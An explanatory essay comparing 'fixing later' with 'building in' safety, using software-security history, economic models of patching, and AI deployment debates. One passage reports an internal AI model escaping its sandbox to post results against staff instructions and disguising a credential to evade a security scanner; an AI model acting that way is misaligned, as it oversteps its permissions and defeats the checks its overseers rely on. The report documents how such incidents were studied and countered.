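# Does fixing safety problems after release work? The record of software security and what it implies for AI alignment

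## Fixing after release, in software and in AI

*Fixing later* is the policy of releasing a system and repairing its safety problems as they appear. Most software makers work this way. They ship products with undiscovered flaws, wait for someone to find them, and send out repairs. The alternative, *building in*, is to prevent the problems through design choices made before release. In software, this is also called "secure by design".

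AI companies face the same choice about *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers and users intend. Some people expect to handle alignment problems the way software companies handle security problems. Others cite the history of software security as proof that this approach fails. Both sides rely on the software record, so we start with what happens to a single software flaw.

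### The life of a vulnerability

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner did not intend. Many begin as ordinary programming mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994), a catalogue of 50 documented cases, defines a security flaw as a part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements. Anyone looking for flaws therefore has to know those requirements. This is easy for a password file, which strangers should not be able to read.

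Roger Schell's *Computer Security* (1979) describes, from the attackers' side, a flaw in Multics, Honeywell's shared operating system of the 1970s. Schell was a US Air Force officer who worked on "tiger teams", groups authorized to break into a system to expose its weaknesses. His team broke into Multics, even though he thought it had the best security design of any system they had encountered.

The flaw came from a shortcut the programmers had taken for speed. When a user asked for information, Multics checked that the user had permission and then carried out the request, but the shortcut left a gap between the two steps. A user could submit a permitted request and, after it passed the check, change it into a forbidden one before Multics acted on it.

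Multics machines were already running with this flaw when Schell's team arrived. The *lifetime* of a vulnerability is the time from the release of the flawed code to the discovery or repair of the flaw. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the software's maker does not know of it or no repair exists.

The team then developed an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability, on an Air Force laboratory computer. They used it to attack a large university's Multics system, copied the encrypted password list and broke the cipher. People in the field say that someone has *exploited* a vulnerability only when they have used it to attack a real system, as the team did at the university.

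The team also added a trap door to Honeywell's master copy of Multics, which would let them back in even after Honeywell had repaired the original flaw. The trap door took fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000, and Honeywell distributed the altered copy to every Multics site. According to Schell, Honeywell could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Multics kept a record of unauthorised access, but the team edited it.

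Someone who discovers a vulnerability can disclose it to the maker or the public, and the maker can then issue a *patch*, a change made after release to remove a vulnerability or other fault. Honeywell produced a new Multics computer that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported. The team tried again at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix and broke in through a new flaw that the corrections had created.

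Things often go better than this. Cryptosmith's *Life Cycle of a Security Bug* describes two versions of the cycle. In the milder one, criminals attack people who failed to install a patch, and commentators criticize those users. In the other, criminals attack before the patch exists, so the criticism goes to the maker.

The milder version may be more common. University of Maryland's *Vulnerability Research* summarises a study that followed three well-known vulnerabilities over time. In all three cases, patches were available long before there were many break-ins, and break-ins rose sharply when someone automated the attack, not when the flaw became public. Three famous cases cannot establish a general rate, but they show that many systems can remain unpatched long after a fix is published.

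A *class of flaw* is a group of vulnerabilities with one underlying cause, which a single design change may remove together. The best-known class is memory errors. Suppose a program sets aside room for twenty characters and then accepts thirty. The extra ten overwrite whatever is stored next to that space in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can sometimes take control of the program. *Memory safety* is the property that a program cannot read or write memory outside the areas meant for it. A patch removes one memory error, while a programming language that enforces memory safety removes nearly all of them from the code written in it, including those nobody would have found.

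### What a maker can change in a released AI model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, computers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In *fine-tuning*, the later and smaller stages, developers adjust the same weights again to shape the model's behaviour. They may use example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, or rewards for finishing tasks (reinforcement learning). Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, there is usually no line of code to correct when it goes wrong.

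The maker still has several options after release. The quickest is to change the instructions, the text that the maker places in front of every conversation and can rewrite in minutes. The maker can also add filters, separate programs that examine requests or answers and block some of them. Neither option changes the model's weights, so the tendency that caused the problem remains. Further fine-tuning does change the weights, but developers cannot choose exactly which behaviours change as a result. Retraining the model from an earlier stage changes it more thoroughly but costs far more. The maker can also withdraw the model altogether.

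To *retrofit* a system is to add a safety property that it was designed or trained without. Further fine-tuning after release is a clear case. Much ordinary alignment training also counts, even when it happens before release, because it adds restraint to a model that pretraining produced without any.

How far a change reaches depends on where the model runs. *Hosted* models run only on their maker's computers, so a change reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. Honeywell never had this advantage. *Open-weight* models have files that anyone can download and keep. Their makers can publish an improved version, but they cannot make anyone use it or take the old one back.

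### Penetrate and patch

MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the argument over fixing later to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s. Earlier computers ran one person's program after another. Time-sharing machines held many people's programs in main memory at once, while the users sat unseen at separate terminals. This was a great saving. Universities were relaxed about the risks, but the US military could not be, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machine. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that such a system had to treat the programs running on it as hostile.

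A task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware reported on the problem in 1970. Schell thought its report listed the difficulties but offered almost no solutions, so in February 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel under the consultant James Anderson. That panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), is the source of much that people still say about building security in.

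Anderson's panel observed that no known tiger team had ever failed to break into its target. The panel also argued that a tiger team cannot show that a system is secure. Even after the maker corrects the flaws a team finds, nobody knows whether others remain, and a team that finds nothing may just not have been very good. The panel thought repairing existing systems was unlikely to work. Their designers had assumed well-meaning users and built controls only to contain accidents, and local patches could not make up for the lack of a consistent underlying principle.

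Schell, Downey and Popek (1973) wrote in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems* that finding and fixing flaws does not much hinder an attacker who can still find and use one that remains. These were internal working notes, and the Air Force stated that publishing them did not mean it approved of their conclusions.

By 1979 Schell had several cases to report, including that of GCOS, an operating system that the Pentagon used for secret work. His team broke into it. Some advocates replied that government designers knew more about security and would avoid such mistakes. An intelligence organisation put substantial effort into fixing basically the same system, but the team got around the fixes and could use that machine to reach classified information on other computers in its network. GCOS was also chosen for a major command and control system, under a contract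 that required security. The evaluators found so many deep flaws that they judged the system beyond practical repair.

Schell gave reasons for the pattern. New attackers tend to find new flaws, even after earlier teams have found all they could. Flaws come from human oversight in hard design problems, not from stupidity, so the people writing the fixes are liable to err in the same way. Attackers can also practise on another copy of the system, where nobody is watching. Schell called this cycle the "penetrate and patch treadmill". Fifteen years later, Landwehr and colleagues used "penetrate and patch" as the established name for early work in computer security, and described the task as unending in most cases. They added that analysts sometimes found flaws that nobody could repair, because the system depended on them to operate.

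One weakness of this evidence is that Schell took part in every break-in he described and was writing to defend a research programme that the Air Force had just cancelled. The Anderson panel is not fully independent either, because Schell commissioned it. The number of systems is also small. But the results all agree, and the companies and agencies that lost these contests had strong reasons to want a different outcome.

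The patched systems failed to meet the Air Force's standard, which was a machine that no hostile user could ever get past. Schell and colleagues explained that military information, once lost, is irretrievable, and no court can offer a remedy. A business can often sue, insure itself or absorb the loss. The University of Maryland researchers, looking at ordinary internet break-ins, found it disappointing that a 1998 conference panel still described the state of the art as penetrate and patch, but they thought that prompt patching could provide "a reasonable level of security". The Air Force studies are good evidence that patching cannot guarantee security, but whether it provides enough security depends on how much harm a single failure would do.

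Schell's remedy was the *security kernel*, a small, isolated part of the system through which every request for information must pass. If the kernel is small enough, its designers can prove that it follows a mathematical statement of the access rules, and flaws elsewhere in the system can no longer expose protected information. Schell claimed that such a design would resist even attacks its designers "never contemplated". This proved hard to achieve in full. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe hidden channels for leaking information that designers could not feasibly eliminate, and a commercial market that undercut the most secure products. Most software makers kept patching, and large ones such as Microsoft took decades to change policy.

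### The two positions on AI

The best-known case for releasing AI systems and learning from the results comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which calls the policy *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (about March 2025) explains how the company came to it. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive in one sudden jump. It reasoned that practice was the only way to prepare for the jump and that caution with weak systems was good practice, so it at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 model that is weak by present standards. It now expects a continuous series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

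Much depends on the word "continuous", because lessons from one model protect the users of the next only if the two fail in similar ways. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. The company also describes tests before release, several layers of safeguards, and the option of limiting a risky model to trusted users. It advises anyone who shares a capable model's weights to consider first how a malicious person might modify them. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI acknowledged that the balance of benefit and harm could shift, and said it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

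Critics doubt that the company would recognise such a moment in time. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that its 2025 statement tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Schell had the same worry about the Air Force. He opened his 1979 article with an invented KGB briefing in which an officer is delighted that the Americans will not correct their computers until they have verified examples of an attack. However, OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 statement that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised.

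OpenAI's newer wording is based on an actual case, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The case involved an internal model that could work on one task for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, an internal messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and made the submission. In another task, it split a login credential into two disguised fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

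OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this sort of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop them. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

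OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so makers must also monitor the model in use and be able to pause it or roll it back. The case supports that conclusion, but its conditions were about as favourable to fixing later as they could be, because a small number of employees were using the model on the maker's own computers with people watching. We can infer rather little from it about a model with millions of users, and nothing about one that anyone can download.

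OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, starts its list of safeguards with containment during research. Iterative deployment is still the company's policy, but safety work is now supposed to begin before deployment.

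In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Jeremiah Grossman (2026) makes a security argument for fixing later, which is that nobody can design against an attack that nobody has invented. He lists ten techniques, from SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web form) to several ways of abusing memory, and says that the designers of the underlying technology anticipated none of them. Attackers found them later, often after the technology was in wide use. He expects the same with AI, and concludes that defenders should watch the places where an AI system can take actions or reach sensitive data, and spend their limited money on defending against what attackers actually do. Grossman published the post on the website of his own company, Root Evidence, and it ends with an offer to preview a product.

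Williams-King and co-authors argue, by analogy with cybersecurity, that safety has to be built into the design of AI systems from the beginning, because patching one failure at a time leaves the cause of the next in place.

Grossman is surely right that some attacks will surprise everyone, but two steps in his argument are weaker than they look. One is his claim that if secure design were enough, "we would have solved cybersecurity already", which follows only if the industry had seriously tried it. In *Happy Anniversary*, a 2013 CERIAS blog post, the Purdue University security researcher Eugene Spafford argued that it had not, because companies wanted to keep their old systems and would not pay for better ones.

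The other weak step is the move from attacks to flaws. Seven of Grossman's ten techniques are memory errors or ways of exploiting them. A designer who had enforced memory safety would have blocked most of what those seven can do without foreseeing any of them, which is what Schell meant by resisting attacks that nobody had contemplated. But the designer needs a precise statement of the property to protect. One sentence is enough to define memory safety, but no such sentence exists for alignment, and OpenAI itself doubts that anyone can write down all human values and intentions as explicit rules. So Grossman's argument may well be stronger for AI than for the software he draws it from.

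### Four conditions for a late fix

Neither side disputes that some late fixes work. A late fix works only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone notices the flaw.
2. The maker repairs it fully.
3. The repair reaches every copy of the system.
4. The flaw has done no irreversible harm first.

Multics shows how each can fail. A hostile team that edited the access record as Schell's team did might have escaped notice for years. Honeywell's corrections introduced a new flaw. The trap door had gone out to every site, so a repair would have had to reach every site too. By then the attackers had the university's passwords.

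If each of the four conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about two times in three. In practice they are not independent, because a flaw that goes unnoticed for longer spreads to more copies and has more time to do damage.

Makers can improve the odds on the first three by searching harder, testing their patches and pushing out updates. The fourth depends on what the flaw does before anyone reacts, which no repair can change. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission to GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked material was a harmless trick for training small models faster.

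## Economic and mathematical models of fixing later

Preventing a flaw costs money even when the flaw would never have mattered. A developer who waits can save that money, and several economists and computer scientists have tried to work out when the saving is worth the risk.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a maker can prevent each possible flaw before release at a cost of *E*. A maker who waits pays only for the repairs that turn out to be necessary. Let *q* be the chance that a given flaw will need a late repair, and *L* the cost of that repair. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw does harm first, and *H* the size of the harm. On average, waiting costs

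*qL + pH*

per possible flaw. It is the better policy as long as this comes to less than *E*.

In an illustrative example, prevention costs 1 per possible flaw (*E* = 1) and a late repair costs 10 (*L* = 10). One possible flaw in twenty needs a late repair (*q* = 0.05), and one in a hundred does harm first (*p* = 0.01). Waiting then costs an average of 0.5 per possible flaw for repairs plus 0.01 × *H* for harm, so it is cheaper than prevention when *H* is below 50. In general, the break-even harm is (*E* − *qL*) / *p*.

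Waiting is cheaper than prevention in this example, even though a late repair costs ten times as much as preventing a flaw, because the maker who prevents flaws pays for all twenty and the maker who waits repairs only one. But the margin is thin. If two of the twenty flaws needed late repairs, the repairs alone would cost as much as prevention, and waiting would save nothing even if the flaws never hurt anyone.

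Now suppose that the harm *H* has no limit. If *H* is one million, waiting costs about 10,000 per flaw, against 1 for prevention. Even if *p* is cut to one in a million, waiting still costs 1.5. For any *p* above zero, a large enough *H* makes waiting cost more than prevention.

This does not quite settle the matter in favour of prevention, because preventive measures sometimes fail and a careful maker also faces some small chance of unlimited harm. The average cost is then infinite under both policies, so the formula can no longer rank them. The policies can still be compared by which leaves the smaller chance of disaster.

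The example also treats flaws one at a time, which understates the value of prevention when many flaws share a cause. Suppose a hundred possible flaws belong to one class, and a single design change costing 20 removes them all. Waiting would cost 50 in late repairs even if no flaw did any harm (*H* = 0), so the design change would be cheaper. Preventing the same flaws one by one would cost 100, which is more than waiting.

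In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson of the 1972 Air Force panel) gives another reason to prefer removing flaws in bulk. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computer against him, has 10 million hours.

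After a year, Paddy, the attacker, has found one bug, while Brian, the defender, has found thousands, but probably not Paddy's. Anderson puts the chance that Brian has found it at 10%, but his own inputs give 1% (10 million hours divided by a billion). Brian can spend ten thousand times as much effort as Paddy and still lose, because he has to find every bug that Paddy might find.

Brian's odds improve if a single fix removes many bugs. Anderson's example is stack overflows, a kind of memory error. If they make up half the bugs that matter for security, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) could perhaps remove them all. But Anderson calculates that this would only double the time Paddy needs. To stop him, Brian would have to remove most of the other classes of bugs too, or have something like Schell's small security kernel. Anderson thought such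 a kernel was unlikely to arrive soon because it would make application developers' work harder.

### Attackers who choose, and makers who do not pay

The break-even formula takes *p* as given, but attackers go where defences are weak. Gordon and Loeb's well-known 2002 model also omits attackers' choices, so the chance of a successful attack depends only on how much the defender spends. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a strategic attacker and found that the defender's best level of spending was generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure. A maker who estimates *p* from a period with few attacks may find that it rises once attackers notice how little the maker has spent.

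The decision also depends on who bears *H*. In the example, prevention becomes worthwhile for society as a whole once the harm exceeds 50, but a maker that bears only a tenth of the harm will wait until it exceeds 500.

Anderson describes a similar pattern among banks. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands it fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money better.

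Some AI developers do bear part of the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a provider's AI model and pay when safety problems arise. These firms will pay more for access to a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition between the firms generally increases that investment. Audits and fines also increase it, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. However, the provider is responding to costs that the firms bear, so harm to other people affects its investment only if a court or regulator makes the provider or one of the firms pay for it.

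### Why software makers release early

The analysis so far omits the cost of delay, which is the largest cost in many software markets. People want the program that other people already use, and switching later is expensive, so one firm often ends up with most of the market. Anderson argues that under these conditions it is perfectly rational to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". On his account, a more scrupulous competitor would have lost, although cynics attribute this attitude to a moral failing in Bill Gates.

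Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, found a second reason, which is that the cost of a software patch barely depends on how many copies have been sold. A car maker that discovers a faulty brake has to repair each car, so at 100 dollars a car, recalling ten million cars costs a billion dollars. A software maker writes the patch once. If that costs 100,000 dollars, it comes to 100 dollars per copy for a product with a thousand users and one cent per copy for one with ten million. (These figures are again only illustrations.) The larger the market, the more a software maker gains by releasing a product early with more bugs and fixing it later. For physical goods, in their analysis, market size does not affect quality.

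Arora and colleagues conclude that a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than is best for society. People who would happily have used a buggy program go without one in the meantime. The monopolist seems to do this because of the same fixed cost of patching. It keeps its price high and sells fewer copies than would be socially best, so it has fewer customers over whom to spread that cost, and it fixes more bugs before release.

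Competition pushes the other way, toward earlier release. In an earlier version of the work, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled two rival firms and found that the one with the more valuable product always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers are still better off because they can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patches. In this model, early release and heavy spending on patches go together, because a firm that has paid for a good patching operation has less to lose by shipping sooner.

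These results make sense for bugs that annoy the person who bought the program. The buyer can weigh the annoyance against the benefit of having the program now, and will pay less for a product that crashes too often. But a vulnerability that lets someone take over the buyer's computer to attack a third party hardly affects what the buyer will pay. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon.

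Early release also appeals to firms because customers find bugs. August and Niculescu (2013) model this in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*. In their model, bugs turn up at a rate proportional to the number still in the code. The rate also depends on the firm's testers before release and, after release, on the number of customers, the share who report errors, and how much each one contributes. With enough customers, the public finds bugs faster than the firm could. Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in its Office XP programs.

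Even so, better reporting does not always favour an earlier release. August and Niculescu found cases in which a firm should wait longer when its customers report more. Their model also includes a cost for lost goodwill, proportional to the number of remaining bugs and the number of users. A bug found while there are few users therefore costs relatively little, which is a reason to begin with a small release. All of this works best for faults that software can easily detect, such as crashes. If an intruder extracts a program's database without causing an error, the reporting software detects nothing wrong.

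### Patches that arrive at once, and patches that do not

A patch may cost nothing to copy, but it protects a machine only once it is installed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) includes this delay in a game-theoretic analysis of releasing AI models that can help people find vulnerabilities. If a company releases such a model to everyone, defenders and attackers get it on the same day. Defenders can use it to write patches, but the patches spread at a rate that does not depend on how good the model is, and an attacker who is ready early does damage in the meantime. If the company gives the model to defenders first, attackers remain one generation behind, and defenders can start spreading their patches before the attack begins. The analysis covers a series of real releases, up to Anthropic's step from its Opus 4.6 model to Mythos Preview.

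Hosted software avoids the delay, but its vendor bears more of the cost of defects because it has to handle failures that customers would otherwise handle themselves. One might therefore expect the vendor to be more careful.

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, found that a vendor that hosts its own software profits most by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, and then patching a smaller proportion of those defects. The hosting vendor makes more money despite its higher costs from defects.

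Customers do not necessarily lose out. According to *Patching the Cloud*, the number of defects left after patching may be *lower* than the socially efficient number, the point at which removing one more defect would cost more than leaving it in. Even the laxer vendor may therefore remove too many defects. As with Arora and colleagues, the result depends on how much harm a defect can do. A vendor can act on this result only if it knows which defects do little harm.

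The result implies that an AI company has a reason to release a hosted model in a worse state if it can repair the model quickly. If the company overestimates how well its repairs work, it will take on more risk than it intended.

### A defender who learns only from attacks

The models so far describe when a firm should ship. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) instead models a defender who responds only to past attacks, and proves that this defender can do almost as well as one who knew the whole system in advance. This is the best theoretical support for fixing later.

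The model starts with an *attack graph*, a map of points and arrows. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server". Each arrow, or *edge*, is a step from one state to another, such as moving from the web server to the database behind it. An attack is a path along these edges from a fixed starting point. The attacker collects a reward at each point on the path, perhaps a small one at the web server and a large one at the database, where the credit card numbers are.

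The defender has a budget to divide among the edges. Spending money on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use but never closes it completely. Some edges are harder to defend than others, which Barth and colleagues compare to walling off hallways, where a wider hallway takes more bricks to reach a given height.

The game then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and picks a path. The defender then learns only which edges the attacker used and how hard those edges are to defend. The defender never sees the attacker's rewards or any edge that hasn't been attacked.

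The defender gives a weight to every edge that has been used in an attack, increases that weight by some factor with each further attack through the edge, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If two edges are equally easy to defend and the factor is two, then after three attacks through the first edge and one through the second, their weights are 8 and 2, so the first gets 80% of the budget and the second gets 20%. If the next attack comes through a third edge that the defender had never noticed, that edge gets a weight of 2, and the shares become 67%, 17% and 17%.

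A defender using a huge factor would spend almost the whole budget on defending against the most recent attack, while one using a factor barely above one would hardly react to it. Barth and colleagues reduce the factor as the defender sees more attacks. By their formula, a defender who knows of ten edges should use a factor of about 1.65 after ten attacks and about 1.07 after a thousand.

The paper measures the reactive defender's performance by the attacker's *return on attack*, which is everything the attacker gains divided by everything the attacker spends. It compares the reactive defender with the best *fixed* defence, whose designer knows every edge and every reward but has to choose one division of the budget and keep it. The theorem is that for any ε greater than zero, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed defence,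 as long as the game lasts long enough. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's return is at most 10% higher. This holds even if the attacker knows the defender's rule, and whether or not the attacker behaves rationally.

Barth and colleagues give a formula for how many attacks it takes before their guarantees apply. For a system with 100 edges and a single way in, rated at one unit on their scale of ease of defense, the 10% margin is guaranteed after about 47,000 attacks. A guarantee that the attacker will do no more than twice as well takes about 1,600. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real defender might do well much sooner. But a bank that fends off thousands of small frauds a week could reach these numbers within months, while a company that expects three serious break-ins in a decade would not come close.

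A reactive defender sometimes does better than one who plans ahead. Suppose ten doors lead to ten rooms, one of which contains all the treasure, and the planner does not know which. The planner has to guard all ten doors equally, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the whole budget went to guarding the right one. The reactive defender learns which door matters by watching where the attacker goes. Similarly, a software company might discover five equally severe vulnerabilities in its product while attackers know about only one. Spending equally on all five then wastes money.

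### The conditions on the theorem

Barth and colleagues say their result holds only if no single attack can be catastrophic and the defender can move money around without penalty and see past attacks.

The rule only works if the defender survives each attack. The defender spends nothing until it has seen an attack, so the first one costs the attacker nothing. The same is true of any later attack that uses only edges nobody has attacked before. The theorem still holds because it adds up gains and costs over the whole game, where a few such attacks among 47,000 barely change the totals. But the first attack matters a great deal if it destroys the company. Barth and colleagues write that reactive approaches are poorly suited to catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

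A security budget is easy to reallocate when it pays for staff. A head of security can move people from the firewall to the database next week. Money already spent on an architecture is much harder to reallocate. A company that has written thirty million lines of code in a language without memory safety cannot switch languages after an attack without rewriting that code.

Barth and colleagues suggest detecting attacks with tools such as intrusion detection systems. The rule gives no weight to an edge that an attacker has used without leaving a trace, as the Air Force team did when it edited the Multics record. The defender would keep strengthening the edges used by attackers it had detected.

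The theorem also assumes that both defenders work on the same graph with the same budget. They differ in what they know and when they can move money, but neither can redesign the system. The theorem therefore compares reacting with a well-informed but inflexible way of spending on protection. It does not cover design changes such as adopting a memory-safe language, which would delete edges from the graph, so it is not evidence against building security in.

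It also doesn't vindicate the penetrate-and-patch cycle that Schell complained about. Barth and colleagues expect "myopic bug chasing" to fail. They advise defenders to remember all past attacks, give older ones less weight, and avoid overreacting to the latest. They also model broader decisions than patching, such as how many people to assign to a whole category of problem.

### The iterated weakest link

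Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. A defender protects something valuable against several threats, each with its own defence. The attacker knows what each method of attack costs and always uses the cheapest one still open, provided it is profitable. The defender can only estimate these costs, and so may protect the wrong things. They call the model the *iterated weakest link* because each time the defender closes the weakest point, the attacker moves to the next weakest.

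In the model's main example, an asset worth 1 million dollars earns 5% a year and faces 25 threats. Each successful attack takes 25,000 dollars. The cheapest method costs the attacker 15,000 dollars, the next 16,000, and so on. A defender who knew this order would block only the eleven cheapest methods, because the twelfth would cost the attacker 26,000 dollars, more than the attack would bring in.

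The table shows what happens as the defender's estimates get worse. The level of uncertainty is roughly the typical error in those estimates, in thousands of dollars.

| Uncertainty | Defences, if the only chance is at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
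| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With a little uncertainty, a defender who can add protection later starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but still earns a return of 52.8% on security spending, compared with 31.2% for a defender who must decide everything at the start. The return is higher because the money goes to weaknesses that attackers have shown to be real. Böhme and Moore suggest that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures.

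When uncertainty is high, a defender who has only one chance to choose defences does not defend at all, because any set of defences they can afford will probably miss the weakest link. Defending is then worthwhile only if the defender can react later.

The history of British payment cards gives the model some empirical support. When banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN, they correctly expected less fraud in shops, but they did not foresee how fast criminals would move to foreign cash machines and purchases that don't require presenting the card. Many banks then began to issue devices to check PINs for online payments. Waiting worked tolerably because each fraud was small and the banks could see it in their accounts. Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the defender's own losses, so a strategy that is rational for the firm can still be bad for the public.

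The original model begins at release. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) adds the period before it, when developers can review the design and test the code. In this model, that work removes the cheapest attacks and gives the developers a better idea of what remains.

Without any early reviews or tests, and with high uncertainty, the return on security spending in the example was 25.1%. One review and one test raised it to 34.5%, slightly above the 33.5% for a defender with perfect knowledge but no early work. The best combination tried, 8 reviews and 24 tests, gave 44.6%. At 25 of each, the return fell to 42.6%, because the extra work cost more than its findings were worth. The best plan also left some protection for after release. It had three defences ready at the start, compared with eleven for the defender with perfect knowledge and no early work.

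These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Heitzenrater and colleagues assume that fixing a flaw in the phase where it arises costs a hundredth as much as fixing it in operation. They also assume that developers fix every flaw they find and that every fix is correct. These assumptions almost guarantee that early work pays off, so the finding that the benefit runs out is more informative.

Their calculation covers a single installation, but they note that early work would be much more cost-effective for software with many installations, since the maker pays for it once. This bears on Arora and colleagues' result, because a large market then spreads the cost of prevention over many copies, just as it spreads the cost of writing a patch. It does not spread the cost of installing the patch or the harm done before the patch arrives, because both grow with the number of copies. The case for fixing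 later in a large market therefore rests on the value of releasing early, and the low cost of writing a patch strengthens it less than it first appears to.

### What the models cannot show

All these results are proofs or calculations about hypothetical firms. They show what follows from certain assumptions, and are useful mainly because they make those assumptions explicit. Two independent lines of work, from Barth and colleagues and from Böhme and Moore, favour waiting only where attacks are survivable and changing defences costs little. Neither can establish that a particular system meets those conditions, and for AI that is an empirical question.

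The models also leave out some of the ways repair goes wrong. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender is unsure which of 25 threats is the most pressing, but has a complete list of them and a working defence against each. Someone facing a kind of attack that nobody has thought of has neither. Models that assume every fix is correct also cannot represent Honeywell's experience, where the corrections to Multics let the attackers back in.

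The answers are sensitive to numbers that makers rarely know. In the break-even example, waiting was cheaper up to a harm of 50. If eight flaws in a hundred need a late repair instead of five, that limit drops to 20, and if ten do, it drops to zero. Few makers could estimate *q* that closely before release, and *p* and *H* are even harder to estimate because they depend on what attackers later decide to do.

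The cost of a late repair, *L*, is easier to study, since companies record what they spend. Raising *L* from 10 to 100 in the example would make late repairs cost five times as much as prevention, even if the flaws harmed no one.

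## Studies of what a late fix costs

The usual figure is that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than early in the project. People often confuse this with the claim that organisations spend more on repair every year, but either could be true without the other. If each fix still takes a company's programmers ten minutes but they find twice as many flaws as last year, the cost per fix is unchanged and the total doubles. In the break-even formula, *L* is the cost of a single late repair, while the total also depends on how many flaws need repairing.

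### Boehm's curve

People trust the 100-fold figure mostly because of Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace company TRW. His 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, has a graph of the cost of correcting an error by the phase in which someone finds it. The phases run from requirements (deciding what the program should do) through design, coding and testing to everyday operation. For large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold over these phases.

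In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind this curve. Nearly every later citation they found led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. The book's data came from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Nobody published the individual data points, and it is unclear from the TRW and GTE reports whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

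The graph also has a much flatter dashed line for small projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) repeated the 100-fold figure but added the word "often", and put the ratio for small, noncritical systems nearer 5 to 1. They also thought good architecture could greatly reduce the ratio even for large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules.

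The difference between those two ratios reverses the decision in the break-even example. At 100 to 1, prevention was clearly cheaper, but at 5 to 1, late repairs would cost a quarter as much as prevention.

### The IBM ratios

In another set of numbers, almost as popular, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design supposedly costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Authors usually attribute these numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute".

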